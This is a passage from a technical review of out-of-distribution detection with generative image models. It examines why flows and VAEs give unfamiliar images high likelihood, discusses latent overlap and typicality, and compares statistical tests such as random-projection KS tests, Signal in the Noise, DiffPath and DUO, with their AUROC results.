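For both standard pairs, the encoder's code was usually further from the best available one for OOD images than for familiar ones. This is compatible with the good reconstructions in the same study, because an improvement of 0.1 nats per pixel might be invisible but adds up to about 78 nats over 784 pixels.

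The decoder has to stay fixed while the encoder is refitted to each image. When Xiao and colleagues refitted both, the AUROC for MNIST fell to 0.124, because a flexible decoder can adapt to any single image, whether or not it resembles the training data. An overfitted encoder causes a milder problem, since refitting then improves the results for held-out images too.

Likelihood regret does not show where the better codes are. Refitting μ and σ for both datasets and redrawing the latent histograms could show this. If the codes for digits moved away from those for clothes, the encoder would have caused the original overlap. If they stayed, the decoder would represent digits with codes in the same range as those for clothes.

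The strength of the pull towards the prior seems to matter fairly little. Xiao and colleagues varied the weight of the divergence penalty from 0.1 to 10, and the likelihood's AUROC for MNIST stayed between 0.154 and 0.231. But other details of the VAE can matter a great deal. In *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) obtained an AUROC of 0.931 from the likelihood alone on the same pair of datasets, so their VAE hardly showed the paradox. Combining the likelihood with the reconstruction term, the divergence penalty and two other measures of the encoder's Gaussian raised the AUROC to 0.998.

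*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* criticises likelihood regret and similar scores for reducing a model to one or a few numbers. A latent histogram keeps more detail about one coordinate, but its meaning depends on the model:

| Observation | Reading for a VAE | Reading for Glow |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate overlaps | The codes may coincide or differ elsewhere, so check the reconstructions | The codes still differ if the distributions share no images |
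| One coordinate separates | The images differ, but the decoder may not use this coordinate | The images differ, and this coordinate makes it visible |
| A coordinate follows the prior for every dataset | The model may not use it | The differences lie in other coordinates or in their relationships |
| An OOD image decodes to itself | Its code differs from those that decode to training images | This is expected for every image |
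| Refitting the code greatly improves the bound | The encoder chose a poor code | Does not apply, because the code is exact |

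## Why the position of a code does not settle its likelihood

When a latent histogram shows digits landing among clothes, it is tempting to conclude that their position explains their high likelihood. That conclusion runs together four properties that can occur separately:

- The codes overlap with the training codes, in one coordinate or jointly.
- The codes lie where the prior is dense.
- The codes lie in the prior's typical set, the region that holds nearly all of its probability.
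- The images have a high likelihood, which in a flow depends on the volume term as well as the prior density.

With a standard Gaussian prior, the density of a code depends only on its length ‖z‖, which is its distance from the origin:

log p(z) = −½‖z‖² − (d/2) log 2π,

where d is the number of latent coordinates. Two codes of equal length have the same prior density, even if they point in opposite directions and decode to completely different images.

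### Latent density and volume in Glow

Nalisnick and colleagues split the log-likelihood of their Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 into the prior density term and the volume term, and plotted a histogram of each. The codes of SVHN's house numbers had slightly lower prior density than those of CIFAR-10 images, as one would hope for unfamiliar images. But the volume term was clearly higher for the house numbers, by enough to give them the higher likelihood overall.

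The volume term must supply all of the house numbers' lead of about 2,290 nats, plus enough to make up for the lower prior density of their codes. If we kept the volume terms fixed and moved these codes away from the origin, their length would have to rise from about 55 to about 87 before the lead disappeared. If the CIFAR-10 codes follow the prior, nearly all of them have lengths between 53 and 58. The two sets of codes would then be far apart long before the likelihoods were equal, so the paradox does not require latent overlap.

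Training rewards a large volume term, which means that small changes in the pixels produce large changes in the code. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that this contradicts a long tradition of penalising networks for such sensitivity. The reward applies only at the training images, but the objective does not prevent the flow from stretching space even more around an image of a house number.

### A Glow with a constant volume term

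To test whether the volume term caused SVHN's higher likelihood, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a second Glow whose coupling layers shift their inputs without scaling them. The layers that mix the channels still change volume, but by a factor that depends only on the weights, so the volume term is the same for every image and cancels out of any comparison. SVHN still had a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 training images.

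In this model, the whole difference in likelihood must come from the prior density, so the house-number codes must have a smaller average squared length than the CIFAR-10 codes. In the ordinary Glow, their average squared length is slightly larger. The paradox of higher likelihood for the unfamiliar images can therefore occur whether their codes are, on average, closer to the origin than the CIFAR-10 codes or slightly farther from it.

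*Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) also finds that the volume term is not the only cause of poor detection. In its experiment on synthetic data, likelihood-based detection worsened as the number of dimensions grew, regardless of the volume term.

For the constant-volume Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues' quadratic approximation gives

mean log p(SVHN) − mean log p(CIFAR-10) ≈ ½(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²).

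The three numbers are the amounts by which CIFAR-10's pixel variance exceeds SVHN's in each colour channel, summed over all positions in the image. The α's depend on the network's weights, but their squares cannot be negative, so the formula predicts higher likelihood for SVHN with almost any weights. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, because the two datasets have roughly the same average image and SVHN varies less around it.

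The approximation is accurate only near the average image and assumes that both datasets have the same average, so it predicts which dataset scores higher better than it predicts the size of the difference. The sign of the predicted difference is the same for any log-concave prior, meaning one whose log-density never curves upwards, such as a Laplace or logistic distribution. The argument does not cover the bimodal prior that Kamoi and Kobayashi used, because a prior with two distant peaks is not log-concave.

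Experiments that change image contrast confirm that pixel variance affects likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced the contrast by moving all pixels closer to mid-grey, the likelihood of both CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose. When Zhang and colleagues doubled the contrast of SVHN, its likelihoods under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 coincided with those of CIFAR-10. Changing the contrast of an SVHN image doesn't change the house number it shows, so such a likelihood is little evidence of an image's content.

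### The typical set

The density of a standard Gaussian prior in d dimensions is highest at the origin, but when d is large, draws from the prior almost never land near it. The square of each coordinate has mean 1 and variance 2, so the squared length of a draw has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). For d = 784, the mean is 784 and the standard deviation is 39.6, so nearly every draw has a length between 26 and 30. These draws lie in a thin shell of radius √d = 28, called the typical set.

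Draws almost never land near the centre because the region around it has so little volume. The density at the origin is e³⁹² times as high as on the shell, but a ball with half the shell's radius has only 2⁻⁷⁸⁴, or about e⁻⁵⁴³, of the volume inside the shell. This difference in volume more than cancels the higher density.

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, use a definition that works for any distribution. A point is typical if −log p is within a small margin ε of its average over the distribution. For a standard Gaussian, this becomes

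½ |d − ‖z‖²| ≤ ε,

so a code can be atypical because its density is too high as well as too low. They suspected that this explains the paradox, since the images with the highest density need not be ones that the model generates. An all-black image had the highest density of any input they tested on their Fashion-MNIST model, yet they never saw the model generate one. Other researchers blame errors in the fitted model instead, as Bomatter and colleagues note.

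A latent histogram barely shows the difference between density and typicality. Suppose d = 784 and the held-out codes follow the prior, while the OOD codes have independent coordinates with mean 0 and variance 0.5. In any one coordinate, the overlap is about 83%, and the OOD histogram looks like a slightly narrower version of the held-out one.

The expected squared length of the OOD codes is 784 × 0.5 = 392 instead of 784, a difference of nearly ten standard deviations. The joint overlap is less than one in a billion. Yet these codes lie where the prior is denser, with a log-density that is on average

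½(784 − 392) = 196 nats

higher than for held-out codes. In a flow with a constant volume term, the OOD images would have a higher likelihood by the same amount, or 0.36 bits per dimension. The paradox would then appear even though a detector that measured the length of each code would almost never confuse the two datasets.

### Unfamiliar codes on the shell

Length can also miss differences that a histogram shows clearly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* gives the example of a five-dimensional code with √5 in its first entry and zeros elsewhere. The code lies exactly on the shell because its length is √5, but a value that far from zero is unusual for a single coordinate. With 784 coordinates, the first entry would be 28, or 28 standard deviations from the prior's mean.

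| Code with 784 entries | Length | Log prior density, compared with the shell | Position in single-coordinate histograms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical draw from the prior | about 28 | about 0 | Among the training codes |
| All zeros | 0 | +392 nats | At the centre of every histogram |
| Draw with variance 0.5 per coordinate | about 19.8 | about +196 nats | Among the training codes |
| 28 in the first entry, zeros elsewhere | 28 | 0 | Far outside the first histogram, at the centre of the rest |

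The table has no likelihood column because any of these codes could belong to an image with a high or low likelihood, depending on the volume term.

Osada and colleagues found a similar problem in practice with adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. Using a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, they scored each image by how far the length of its code was from √3072, or about 55.4. On one type of adversarial example, made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, this score had an AUROC of 0.511, little better than guessing. When they split the codes into parts of 2,688 and 384 entries and measured each part separately, both lengths differed from those of ordinary images, but the differences cancelled in the total length.

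Code length detected another attack well, with an AUROC of 0.990. The attack produced codes with a median length of 63.87, and Osada and colleagues calculate that a draw from the prior has less than one chance in 2⁵⁸ of being that long. A code far from the shell is therefore strong evidence that the input is unusual, but almost any input could have a code on the shell.

Zhang and colleagues showed that an unfamiliar image can easily have a code on the shell. For their Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST, the log prior densities of clothing images were close to −1,090, the value expected on the shell of a 768-dimensional Gaussian. The OOD images had different densities because their codes had different lengths. When Zhang and colleagues rescaled the OOD codes onto the shell without changing their direction, the codes still decoded to clear digits and letters, so code length is not a reliable detector.

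Because a flow is invertible, encoding one of these new digits returns the rescaled code. The new digits therefore have codes of exactly the length expected for clothes under the model. However, these 768 entries are only part of the full code. If the remaining entries kept their original values, they could have preserved much of the image by themselves. Even so, a detector that checked only the length of the last stage's code would have accepted the digits.

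Zhang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that the codes of an OOD dataset lie in specific directions, and that draws from the prior almost never point in those directions, whether or not the codes are on the shell. A rough calculation supports this. In 768 dimensions, the chance that a random draw points within 60 degrees of a given direction is below 10⁻⁴⁷. The codes of digit images can therefore lie on a model's shell even though the model almost never generates a digit.

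### Simple images and dense regions

Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, propose that flows map simple images to dense regions of latent space, whatever the images show. They measure an image's complexity C(x) by compressing it without loss and dividing the number of bits by the number of pixel values. Their hypothesis is the inequality

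(ε²/L²)(1 − P) ≤ C₁ exp(C(x)).

P is the prior probability of a small ball of radius ε around the code, L limits how strongly the flow stretches distances there, and C₁ is a constant. For a simpler image the right side is smaller, so the left side may have to shrink too. It can shrink if P grows, which requires a code closer to the origin, or if L grows, which allows a larger volume term. A code closer to the origin or a larger volume term would raise the likelihood.

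But the inequality gives little support to the claim about position. In thousands of dimensions, a small ball contains almost no probability wherever it lies, even at the origin. The factor 1 − P is therefore practically 1 for every code, and only L can make a real difference. The evidence for favoring dense regions has to come from the experiments.

Osada and colleagues trained five kinds of flow on CIFAR-10, including Glow and its constant-volume version. They simplified some CIFAR-10 images by averaging blocks of pixels, made others more complex by adding noise, and tested pure noise smoothed to different degrees. In all five flows, simpler images had higher prior density. In the three flows whose volume term can vary, that term rose with the density.

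For SVHN, they suggest that two effects happen to balance. The house numbers are unfamiliar, which should place their codes outside the shell, but also simple, which pulls the codes inwards. The codes' lengths were close to 55.4, as for CIFAR-10, and distance from the shell separated the two datasets with an AUROC of only 0.479.

We can't observe where more complex house-number images would have landed, but we can check the idea with the noise images. Averaging the noise over larger blocks makes it smoother and simpler. If simplicity moves codes inwards, the noise codes should start outside the shell, cross it as the blocks grow, and end up inside, so that detection fails only at intermediate block sizes.

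| Width of the averaged blocks, in pixels | AUROC of distance from the shell |
|---|---|
| 1 (no averaging) | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.37 |
| 8 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.96 |
| 32 | 1.00 |

The results fit this prediction well. With blocks 4 pixels wide, the codes of the noise images usually had more typical lengths than those of the CIFAR-10 test images, even though the noise does not look like a photograph. This makes it more plausible that SVHN's position on the shell is a coincidence.

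If so, measuring complexity separately should help. Osada and colleagues fitted a joint density to the complexity and prior density of the training images. With Glow, this raised the AUROC for SVHN to 0.915 but lowered it for CelebA from 0.895 to 0.832.

A model can favor simple images without having a latent space. *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (2026) ranked CIFAR-10 test images by the density estimated with five models, including Glow and PixelCNN++. All five rankings placed smooth, clean images at the high-density end and busy, textured ones at the low-density end. The order held for Glow and two other models after retraining on only the lowest-density tenth of the training images. It held for Glow even after training on a single complex image, so the preference does not come from simple images in the training data. PixelCNN++ has no encoder to place simple images near an origin, so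 the position of codes is at most the form this preference takes in flows.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that ranking inputs by density would be unreliable even with a perfect model, because density depends on the coordinates used to describe the data.

Suppose 90% of the data are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the other 10% between 1 and 2. The densities are 0.9 and 0.1, so a density-based detector would rank the second group as more unusual. Stretching the first interval to 18 times its length, without changing the length of the second, lowers the first density to 0.05 and leaves the second at 0.1. This reverses the ranking, even though each group keeps its share of the data and the stretching is reversible.

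Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for any continuous score that stays above some positive number, an invertible change of coordinates can make the density of every point equal to its score. This change only has to stretch or squeeze one coordinate. Another change of coordinates makes the density the same everywhere, so neither low density nor atypicality can identify an outlier.

These maps are contrived, and the proof does not show that trained networks behave like them. But pixel values are a somewhat arbitrary choice of coordinates, since they depend on the camera's sensor and on later processing. Le Lan and Dinh give the example of an image with mostly near-black pixels and a few white ones. The white pixels look like the anomalies, but their values fall within such a narrow range that their density equals that of the black ones. A detector based on density would flag a particular dark grey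 instead.

The second theorem concerns latent codes more directly. For any two points and a Gaussian in two or more dimensions, an invertible map can swap the points' densities while leaving the Gaussian as a whole unchanged. The construction first transforms the Gaussian into a uniform distribution over a cube. It then rotates the inside of a ball until the two points have changed places, with the rotation decreasing to zero at the ball's edge. This rotation keeps the distribution uniform, so reversing the first step restores the Gaussian.

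Adding such a map to the end of a flow would change the codes, but because the map preserves the prior, the model would still generate the same distribution of images and assign every image the same likelihood as before. Suppose codes had 784 coordinates, a digit's code had length 20 and a sneaker's had length 28, and the map swapped these lengths. The digit's log prior density would fall by ½(28² − 20²) = 192 nats, and its volume term would rise by the same amount. Two flows can therefore assign the same likelihood to every image but place different images' codes in the dense region. The split that Nalisnick and colleagues measured is a property of their particular Glow and could not be inferred from the likelihoods alone.

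A change of coordinates does not affect joint overlap, because it leaves the ratio of two densities the same at every point. In the example with two intervals, a second dataset spread evenly from 0 to 2 has an overlap of 0.6 with the first both before and after the stretching.

Le Lan and Dinh recommend scores based on such ratios for the same reason, but note that a ratio requires an explicit guess about how the anomalies are distributed. Joint overlap likewise requires an OOD dataset for comparison, whereas a likelihood can be computed for a single image from an unknown source.

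## Statistical tests that replace reading a histogram by eye

Unlike an overlap coefficient, a statistical test works on new images from an unknown source. It compares their latent codes with the prior or with the codes of familiar images and returns a number. Running the test on held-out images shows how large that number normally is. This removes the dependence on bin widths and visual judgment, but the result still depends on which differences the test measures.

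### Random projections of a batch

Jiang and colleagues developed a test for a batch of images that all come from one source:

1. Encode every image in the batch with the flow.
2. Draw 50 random directions in latent space and project the codes onto each of them.
3. In each direction, calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) distance between the projected codes and a reference distribution.
4. Average the 50 distances. A higher average marks a more unusual batch.

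The KS distance is the largest difference, over all values t, between the share of the batch below t and the share of the reference below t. If 70% of the batch but only 30% of the reference lies below 0, the distance is at least 0.4. The calculation needs no bins. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the KS distance with a divergence computed from 20-bin histograms, the test detected SVHN less well.

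The KS distance between two distributions is at most 1 minus their overlap coefficient. The two are equal for Gaussians with the same width and different centres. For Gaussians with the same centre and different widths, the KS distance is only half that bound, so the test is less sensitive to a change in spread.

Ten draws from a standard Gaussian have an average KS distance of about 0.26 from it by chance alone, so a small batch's score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of held-out batches. The table gives the AUROC for this comparison on RealNVP, with the training codes as the reference.

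| Trained on | OOD images | Batches of 5 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.79 |

Accuracy in distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 was near chance. LSUN is hard to detect because its pixels have nearly the same means and variances as those of CIFAR-10, but batches of 100 raised its AUROC to 1.00. Larger batches do not help when the test score is the likelihood. RealNVP's likelihood, averaged over batches of 10, had an AUROC of 0.01 for SVHN, because it tends to rank SVHN above the in-distribution data and averaging makes that wrong ranking more consistent.

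A near-perfect score for batches still allows individual codes to overlap heavily. An AUROC of A is possible only if the scores of the two kinds of batch have an overlap of at most √(2(1 − A)). If single codes have a joint overlap of o, batches of m independent codes have a joint overlap of at least oᵐ. Together these give

o ≤ (2(1 − A))^(1/(2m)).

By this calculation, which is not in the paper, an AUROC of 0.98 for batches of 10 shows only that the joint overlap of single codes is at most about 0.85.

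In a toy example, Jiang and colleagues compared two Gaussians in the plane, one with a correlation of 0.5 between its coordinates and the other with −0.5. Each coordinate has the same histogram under both Gaussians, but the joint distributions overlap by two thirds. The AUROC rose from 0.67 for batches of 10 points to 0.77 for batches of 20 and 0.96 for batches of 100.

A high score may also not be due to the flow, since the same test can work on raw pixels. With batches of 10, the test on pixels separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST perfectly. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar dataset and SVHN as the unfamiliar one, the AUROC was 0.90 for pixels and 0.97 for RealNVP's codes. When the two datasets were swapped, the flow made a large difference, raising the AUROC from 0.62 for pixels to 0.98 for codes.

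### The prior or the training codes as the reference

Jiang and colleagues also tested their version for perfect flows, which uses the prior as the reference in step 3. It did about as well as the other version on RealNVP but failed badly on Glow. The table shows the AUROC for Glow with batches of 10.

| Trained on | OOD images | Compared with the prior | Compared with training codes |
|---|---|---|---|
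| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST | 0.11 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.18 | 0.58 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.27 | 0.94 |

An AUROC of 0.11 means that batches of digits usually fitted the prior better than batches of held-out clothes. Jiang and colleagues explain that no trained flow is perfect, so the codes of unfamiliar images can be closer to the prior than those of familiar ones. Comparing codes with training codes instead removes the problem because the reference then includes the model's errors on familiar images. A histogram in which the digits' codes closely match the prior could therefore be a sign that they differ from the codes of the clothes.

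In the version with the prior, rotating all the codes in a batch together does not change the expected score, because a standard Gaussian looks the same from every direction. With many random directions, the score depends only on the lengths of the codes and the angles between them. In high dimensions, independent draws from the prior are nearly at right angles to one another. When codes share a common direction, the angles between them are smaller and their projections bunch together. The test can therefore detect that a batch is bunched, but not whether it is bunched where training codes usually lie.

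These results probably overstate how well the method works. Jiang and colleagues chose how long to train each model based on how well the training-code version of their test performed, and settled on only two passes through the data for the Glow trained on CIFAR-10. With a larger Glow, the AUROC for SVHN fell from 0.96 after 5 passes to 0.84 after 100. The separation between familiar and unfamiliar codes can shrink with more training, even as the model's samples improve.

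### A Gaussian fitted to the batch

Zhang and colleagues measure how far a batch of codes diverges from the prior as a whole. Estimating this divergence for an arbitrary distribution in hundreds of dimensions takes far too many samples, so they fit a Gaussian and use its divergence from the prior:

1. Encode the batch. If the prior has a learned mean and variance, rescale the codes so that it becomes a standard Gaussian.
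2. Split each code into its channels and treat every channel as a separate vector.
3. Calculate the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of all these vectors together.
4. Compute ½(−log |Σ| + tr Σ + ‖μ‖² − n), where |Σ| is the determinant, tr Σ is the sum of the variances and n is the number of entries in a vector. A higher value marks a more unusual batch.

Splitting each latent code into its channels makes small batches usable. The last stage of Zhang and colleagues' Glow model outputs 48 channels of 4 by 4 entries, so one image supplies 48 vectors of 16 entries, and five images supply 240. They split by channel because neighbouring entries in the codes of out-of-distribution inputs are correlated in a similar way across channels, and pooling the channels preserves that pattern.

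The formula can be useful even when the codes are not Gaussian. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian has the smallest divergence from the prior, so the formula gives a lower bound on the true divergence when the mean and covariance are exact. Zhang and colleagues say that with very small batches it is better to treat the formula's value as just a statistic.

With Glow, the test detected most out-of-distribution datasets almost perfectly. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, the AUROC was 0.998 with batches of 5. The table shows other pairs, including results for single images.

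| Trained on | OOD images | Single images | Batches of 5 | Batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.826 | 0.976 | 0.998 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.852 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.690 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

Doubling the contrast of SVHN makes it hard to detect by likelihood, but the test's AUROC stayed at 1.000 with batches of 5. The AUROC of a likelihood-based typicality test dropped to 0.335. CIFAR-100 remained difficult, with an AUROC of only about 0.70 even for batches of 200. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the model's failure to learn to generate convincing CIFAR-10 images.

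The tests on VAEs did not use the split because the codes had only 8 to 32 coordinates. The VAE trained on CIFAR-10 needed larger batches than Glow, with an AUROC for SVHN of 0.918 for batches of 25 and 1.000 for batches of 50. These results are evidence that a VAE's codes for two datasets diverged in practice, although nothing guarantees that they will.

A high score does not reveal which kind of difference the test has found. For a Gaussian, the formula separates into

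−½ log |R| + ½ Σᵢ (σᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1 − log σᵢ²),

where R is the matrix of correlation coefficients and μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance of entry i. The term with R is the total correlation, which histograms of single entries cannot show. Zhang and colleagues report only the whole divergence. Reporting the two parts separately would show whether the histograms had missed anything.

### The same test with an AUROC of 0.29

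Jiang and colleagues ran a modified version of this test as a baseline and got an AUROC of 0.29 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, where Zhang and colleagues got 0.976 with batches of the same size. Jiang and colleagues used whole codes, and with only five codes in thousands of dimensions, the covariance matrix has a determinant of zero and −log |Σ| is infinite for every batch. They therefore dropped the covariance and kept only ‖μ‖², the squared length of the batch's mean. They also used RealNVP, whereas Zhang and colleagues used Glow.

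The shortened formula can easily rank batches in the wrong order. For m codes with covariance Σ, the expected squared length of the batch mean is the squared length of the true mean plus tr Σ/m. For 5 draws from a standard Gaussian with 3,072 coordinates, this is 3072/5, or about 614. If the house numbers' codes also had mean 0 but a variance of 0.9 in each coordinate, it would be about 553, and nearly every batch of house numbers would look more normal than a batch drawn from the prior. Zhang and colleagues found that unfamiliar codes are less spread out than familiar ones for pairs of this kind.

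If this is the cause, larger batches should help, because tr Σ/m shrinks and the result then depends mainly on the true mean. The AUROC did rise, from 0.29 to 0.35 with batches of 10 and to 0.46 with batches of 20.

With Glow, the shortened formula worked well for the same two datasets, with an AUROC of 0.96 for batches of 5. It failed for Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, where the AUROC fell from 0.12 to 0.01 as batches grew from 5 to 20 images. Sampling noise cannot explain a failure that gets worse with more data. The Fashion-MNIST codes probably had a true mean farther from zero than the MNIST codes, which would also help explain why Jiang and colleagues' comparison with the prior failed on this model. The full formula with split codes might still have worked, but their experiment does not test it.

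### One code as a sample of thousands

A batch test is no use when a single strange image arrives. Bomatter and colleagues found a way to test one code at a time. Under a standard Gaussian prior, the coordinates are independent and identically distributed, so the 3,072 entries of one code should look like 3,072 draws from a one-dimensional Gaussian. Their method, Signal in the Noise, works as follows:

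1. Run the flow backwards to get the image's code.
2. Test whether the entries are normally distributed, using the Anderson–Darling statistic.
3. Test whether they are independent, using the power spectrum of the code.
4. Convert each result into the share of familiar calibration images that score lower, and keep the larger share as the final score.

The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the D entries and compares them with the Gaussian's cumulative distribution Φ:

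−D − Σᵢ ((2i − 1)/D) · [log Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + log(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))],

where z₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest entry. It grows when the entries have the wrong mean, width or shape. The power spectrum records how strongly the code varies at each spatial frequency. For pure noise, the standard deviation of the power across frequencies equals its mean, so their ratio is 1. A repeating pattern concentrates power in a few frequencies and raises the ratio.

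If the codes are arranged in a table with one row per image and one column per coordinate, a latent histogram shows a column, whereas this method tests a row. The two can disagree. If a flow mapped every unfamiliar image close to the same typical draw from the prior, each code would pass both tests, but every latent histogram would show a narrow spike, which a batch test would detect.

The table gives the AUROC for single images with a flow-matching model.

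| Trained on | OOD images | Likelihood | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.986 |

Because m is 1 here, these figures give a tighter upper bound on overlap than the batch results do. An AUROC of 0.946 means that the joint overlap between the codes of CIFAR-10 and SVHN is at most about 0.33. The upper bound for CelebA is about 0.81, which rules out little.

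On CIFAR-10 images with artificial corruptions, the normality test responded more to changes in brightness, and the independence test responded more to motion blur and pixelation. The score combining the two tests had an average AUROC of 0.85 over 19 corruptions, compared with 0.59 for the likelihood. The combined score's lowest AUROC was 0.60, for altered contrast.

The normality test fails on images with large plain backgrounds. The background remains visible in the code as a patch of nearly constant values, and the test flags the image. This happens with CIFAR-10 images too, so the flow does not turn all images of the kind it was trained on into noise. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the U-Net architecture is the cause.

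### False alarms and missed images

Bomatter and colleagues can limit how often their test flags a familiar image. They use half of the calibration images to convert the statistics into shares and the other half to set the threshold for the final score. For a 5% false-alarm rate, they choose the threshold that 5% of the scores in the second half exceed. A poor flow makes the test miss more unfamiliar images, but it does not raise the false-alarm rate, because the calibration images pass through the same flow.

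They also prove a loose upper limit on the false-alarm rate for finite calibration sets. With 5,000 images and a nominal rate of 5%, the proof guarantees with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 20%. The observed rates on CIFAR-10 test images were close to the nominal ones. The guarantee covers the average over all familiar images, so images with plain backgrounds can still trigger alarms far more often than average. It also requires calibration images from the same source as future inputs, a condition that SVHN's official training and test sets do not quite meet.

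In *Anomaly detection in time-series via inductive biases in the latent space* (2026), a flow's nonlinearity affects how easily a multivariate KS test on its codes detects a violation, but not how often the test raises a false alarm. This result assumes that normal data have exactly Gaussian codes after rescaling, an assumption that calibration on real images does not need.

No comparable guarantee exists for missed images. *Spectral Collapse in Diffusion Inversion* (2026) compares the squared lengths of codes with the distribution expected under the prior, and acknowledges that this can miss strongly correlated patches. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) proves that if different inputs can share a score, every test based on that score alone misses some changes in the data distribution, because probability can move between those inputs without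 changing the distribution of scores. The paper recommends recording several statistics at several noise levels. This reduces the number of changes missed, but the same argument applies whenever different images match on all the recorded statistics. Neither a histogram nor a test that finds no difference therefore establishes overlap.

### DiffPath and codes that look like noise

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) starts from what seems to be the opposite observation. A diffusion model learns to predict the noise in a noisy image, and following its predictions step by step turns an image into a code of the same size. The paper reports that models trained on ImageNet or CelebA also turned images from other datasets into approximately standard Gaussian noise. If the final codes all look alike, a test has to look for differences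 in the steps that lead to them.

DiffPath measures how fast the path a diffusion model takes from an image to noise moves, and how sharply it bends. It fits a density to these measurements on in-distribution training images, then flags new images whose measurements are unlikely under that density. With one model trained on ImageNet, speed alone separated SVHN from CIFAR-10 with an AUROC of 0.856, and bending alone with 0.965. The likelihood of a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10 gave 0.091.

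Bomatter and colleagues write that their method exploits "the exact opposite", because their flow maps unfamiliar images to atypical noise. They contrast deterministic flows with stochastic diffusion models, but DiffPath follows a deterministic path too. When solved exactly, such a path is invertible and preserves the overlap between datasets, so the codes of CIFAR-10 and SVHN cannot both follow the prior exactly, even if both do approximately. Heng and colleagues judged the codes by eye and note that some still contained features of the original image. A code can look like noise and still fail a numerical test, so the two findings are compatible. Running the Anderson–Darling and power-spectrum tests on DiffPath's codes would show how far they are from the prior.

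Paths may be less informative in newer models. According to *Native Extrapolation Awareness in Flow-Based Conditional Generation* (2026), ordinary flow-matching models move unfamiliar inputs along straight paths that look the same as those of valid data. The paper trains its flow model to make the paths of unfamiliar inputs diverge.

Image preparation can also make a method appear to succeed. Bomatter and colleagues point out that when Heng and colleagues tested DiffPath on CIFAR-10 against CelebA, its AUROC was 0.999 when they enlarged the smaller images, which blurs them, and 0.502 when they shrank the larger ones. Bomatter and colleagues shrank the larger images in their own experiments, so their AUROC of 0.671 for this pair is more credible than many higher figures.

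### DUO

*DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) presents another detector, which does not use the final code. It adds noise to an image, uses a diffusion model to remove the noise, and measures the reconstruction error. It also shifts the noisy image slightly in 32 random directions and measures how strongly features inside the network respond. The score is a weighted sum of the two measurements, with weights chosen using only familiar images.

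They explain the need for the second measurement with an example much like Kamoi and Kobayashi's two clusters in the plane. The familiar data lie on two parallel sheets, and the unfamiliar data lie halfway between them. Under heavy noise the model cannot determine which sheet an image came from, so it predicts a point near the middle. It therefore reconstructs the unfamiliar data better than the familiar data. But its uncertainty in the direction between the sheets is greater for the unfamiliar data, and this uncertainty affects how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input.

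Over 12 pairs of datasets, DUO had an average AUROC of 0.897, compared with 0.784 for DiffPath. For models trained on CIFAR-10, DUO scored 0.986 on SVHN, 0.872 on CelebA and 0.876 on CIFAR-100, the dataset on which both batch tests struggled. With a model trained on CIFAR-100, it scored only 0.544 on CelebA. DiffPath scored 0.729 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN in this comparison, well below the 0.965 that Heng and colleagues report, so figures from separate studies are unreliable for ranking DUO against Signal in the Noise. DUO is probably the better choice for only detecting unfamiliar images, but its scores do not show where those images would land in latent space.

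## Whether overlap explains the failure

It is one thing to observe that the codes of digits overlap with those of clothes, and another to say that this is why a model gives digits a high likelihood. The causal claim needs three premises:

1. Overlap is present when the failure occurs.
2. Overlap is absent when the failure does not occur.
3. Changing the overlap changes the failure, with everything else held fixed.

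In a flow, joint overlap cannot explain the failure. It depends only on the images, so it is the same whichever dataset the model is trained on, but the failure occurs only when the model is trained on one of the two. For Glow, "overlap" must therefore mean something weaker, namely that the two datasets' codes fall within the same range in the plotted coordinates. In a VAE, joint overlap can vary, but Kamoi and Kobayashi did not measure it.

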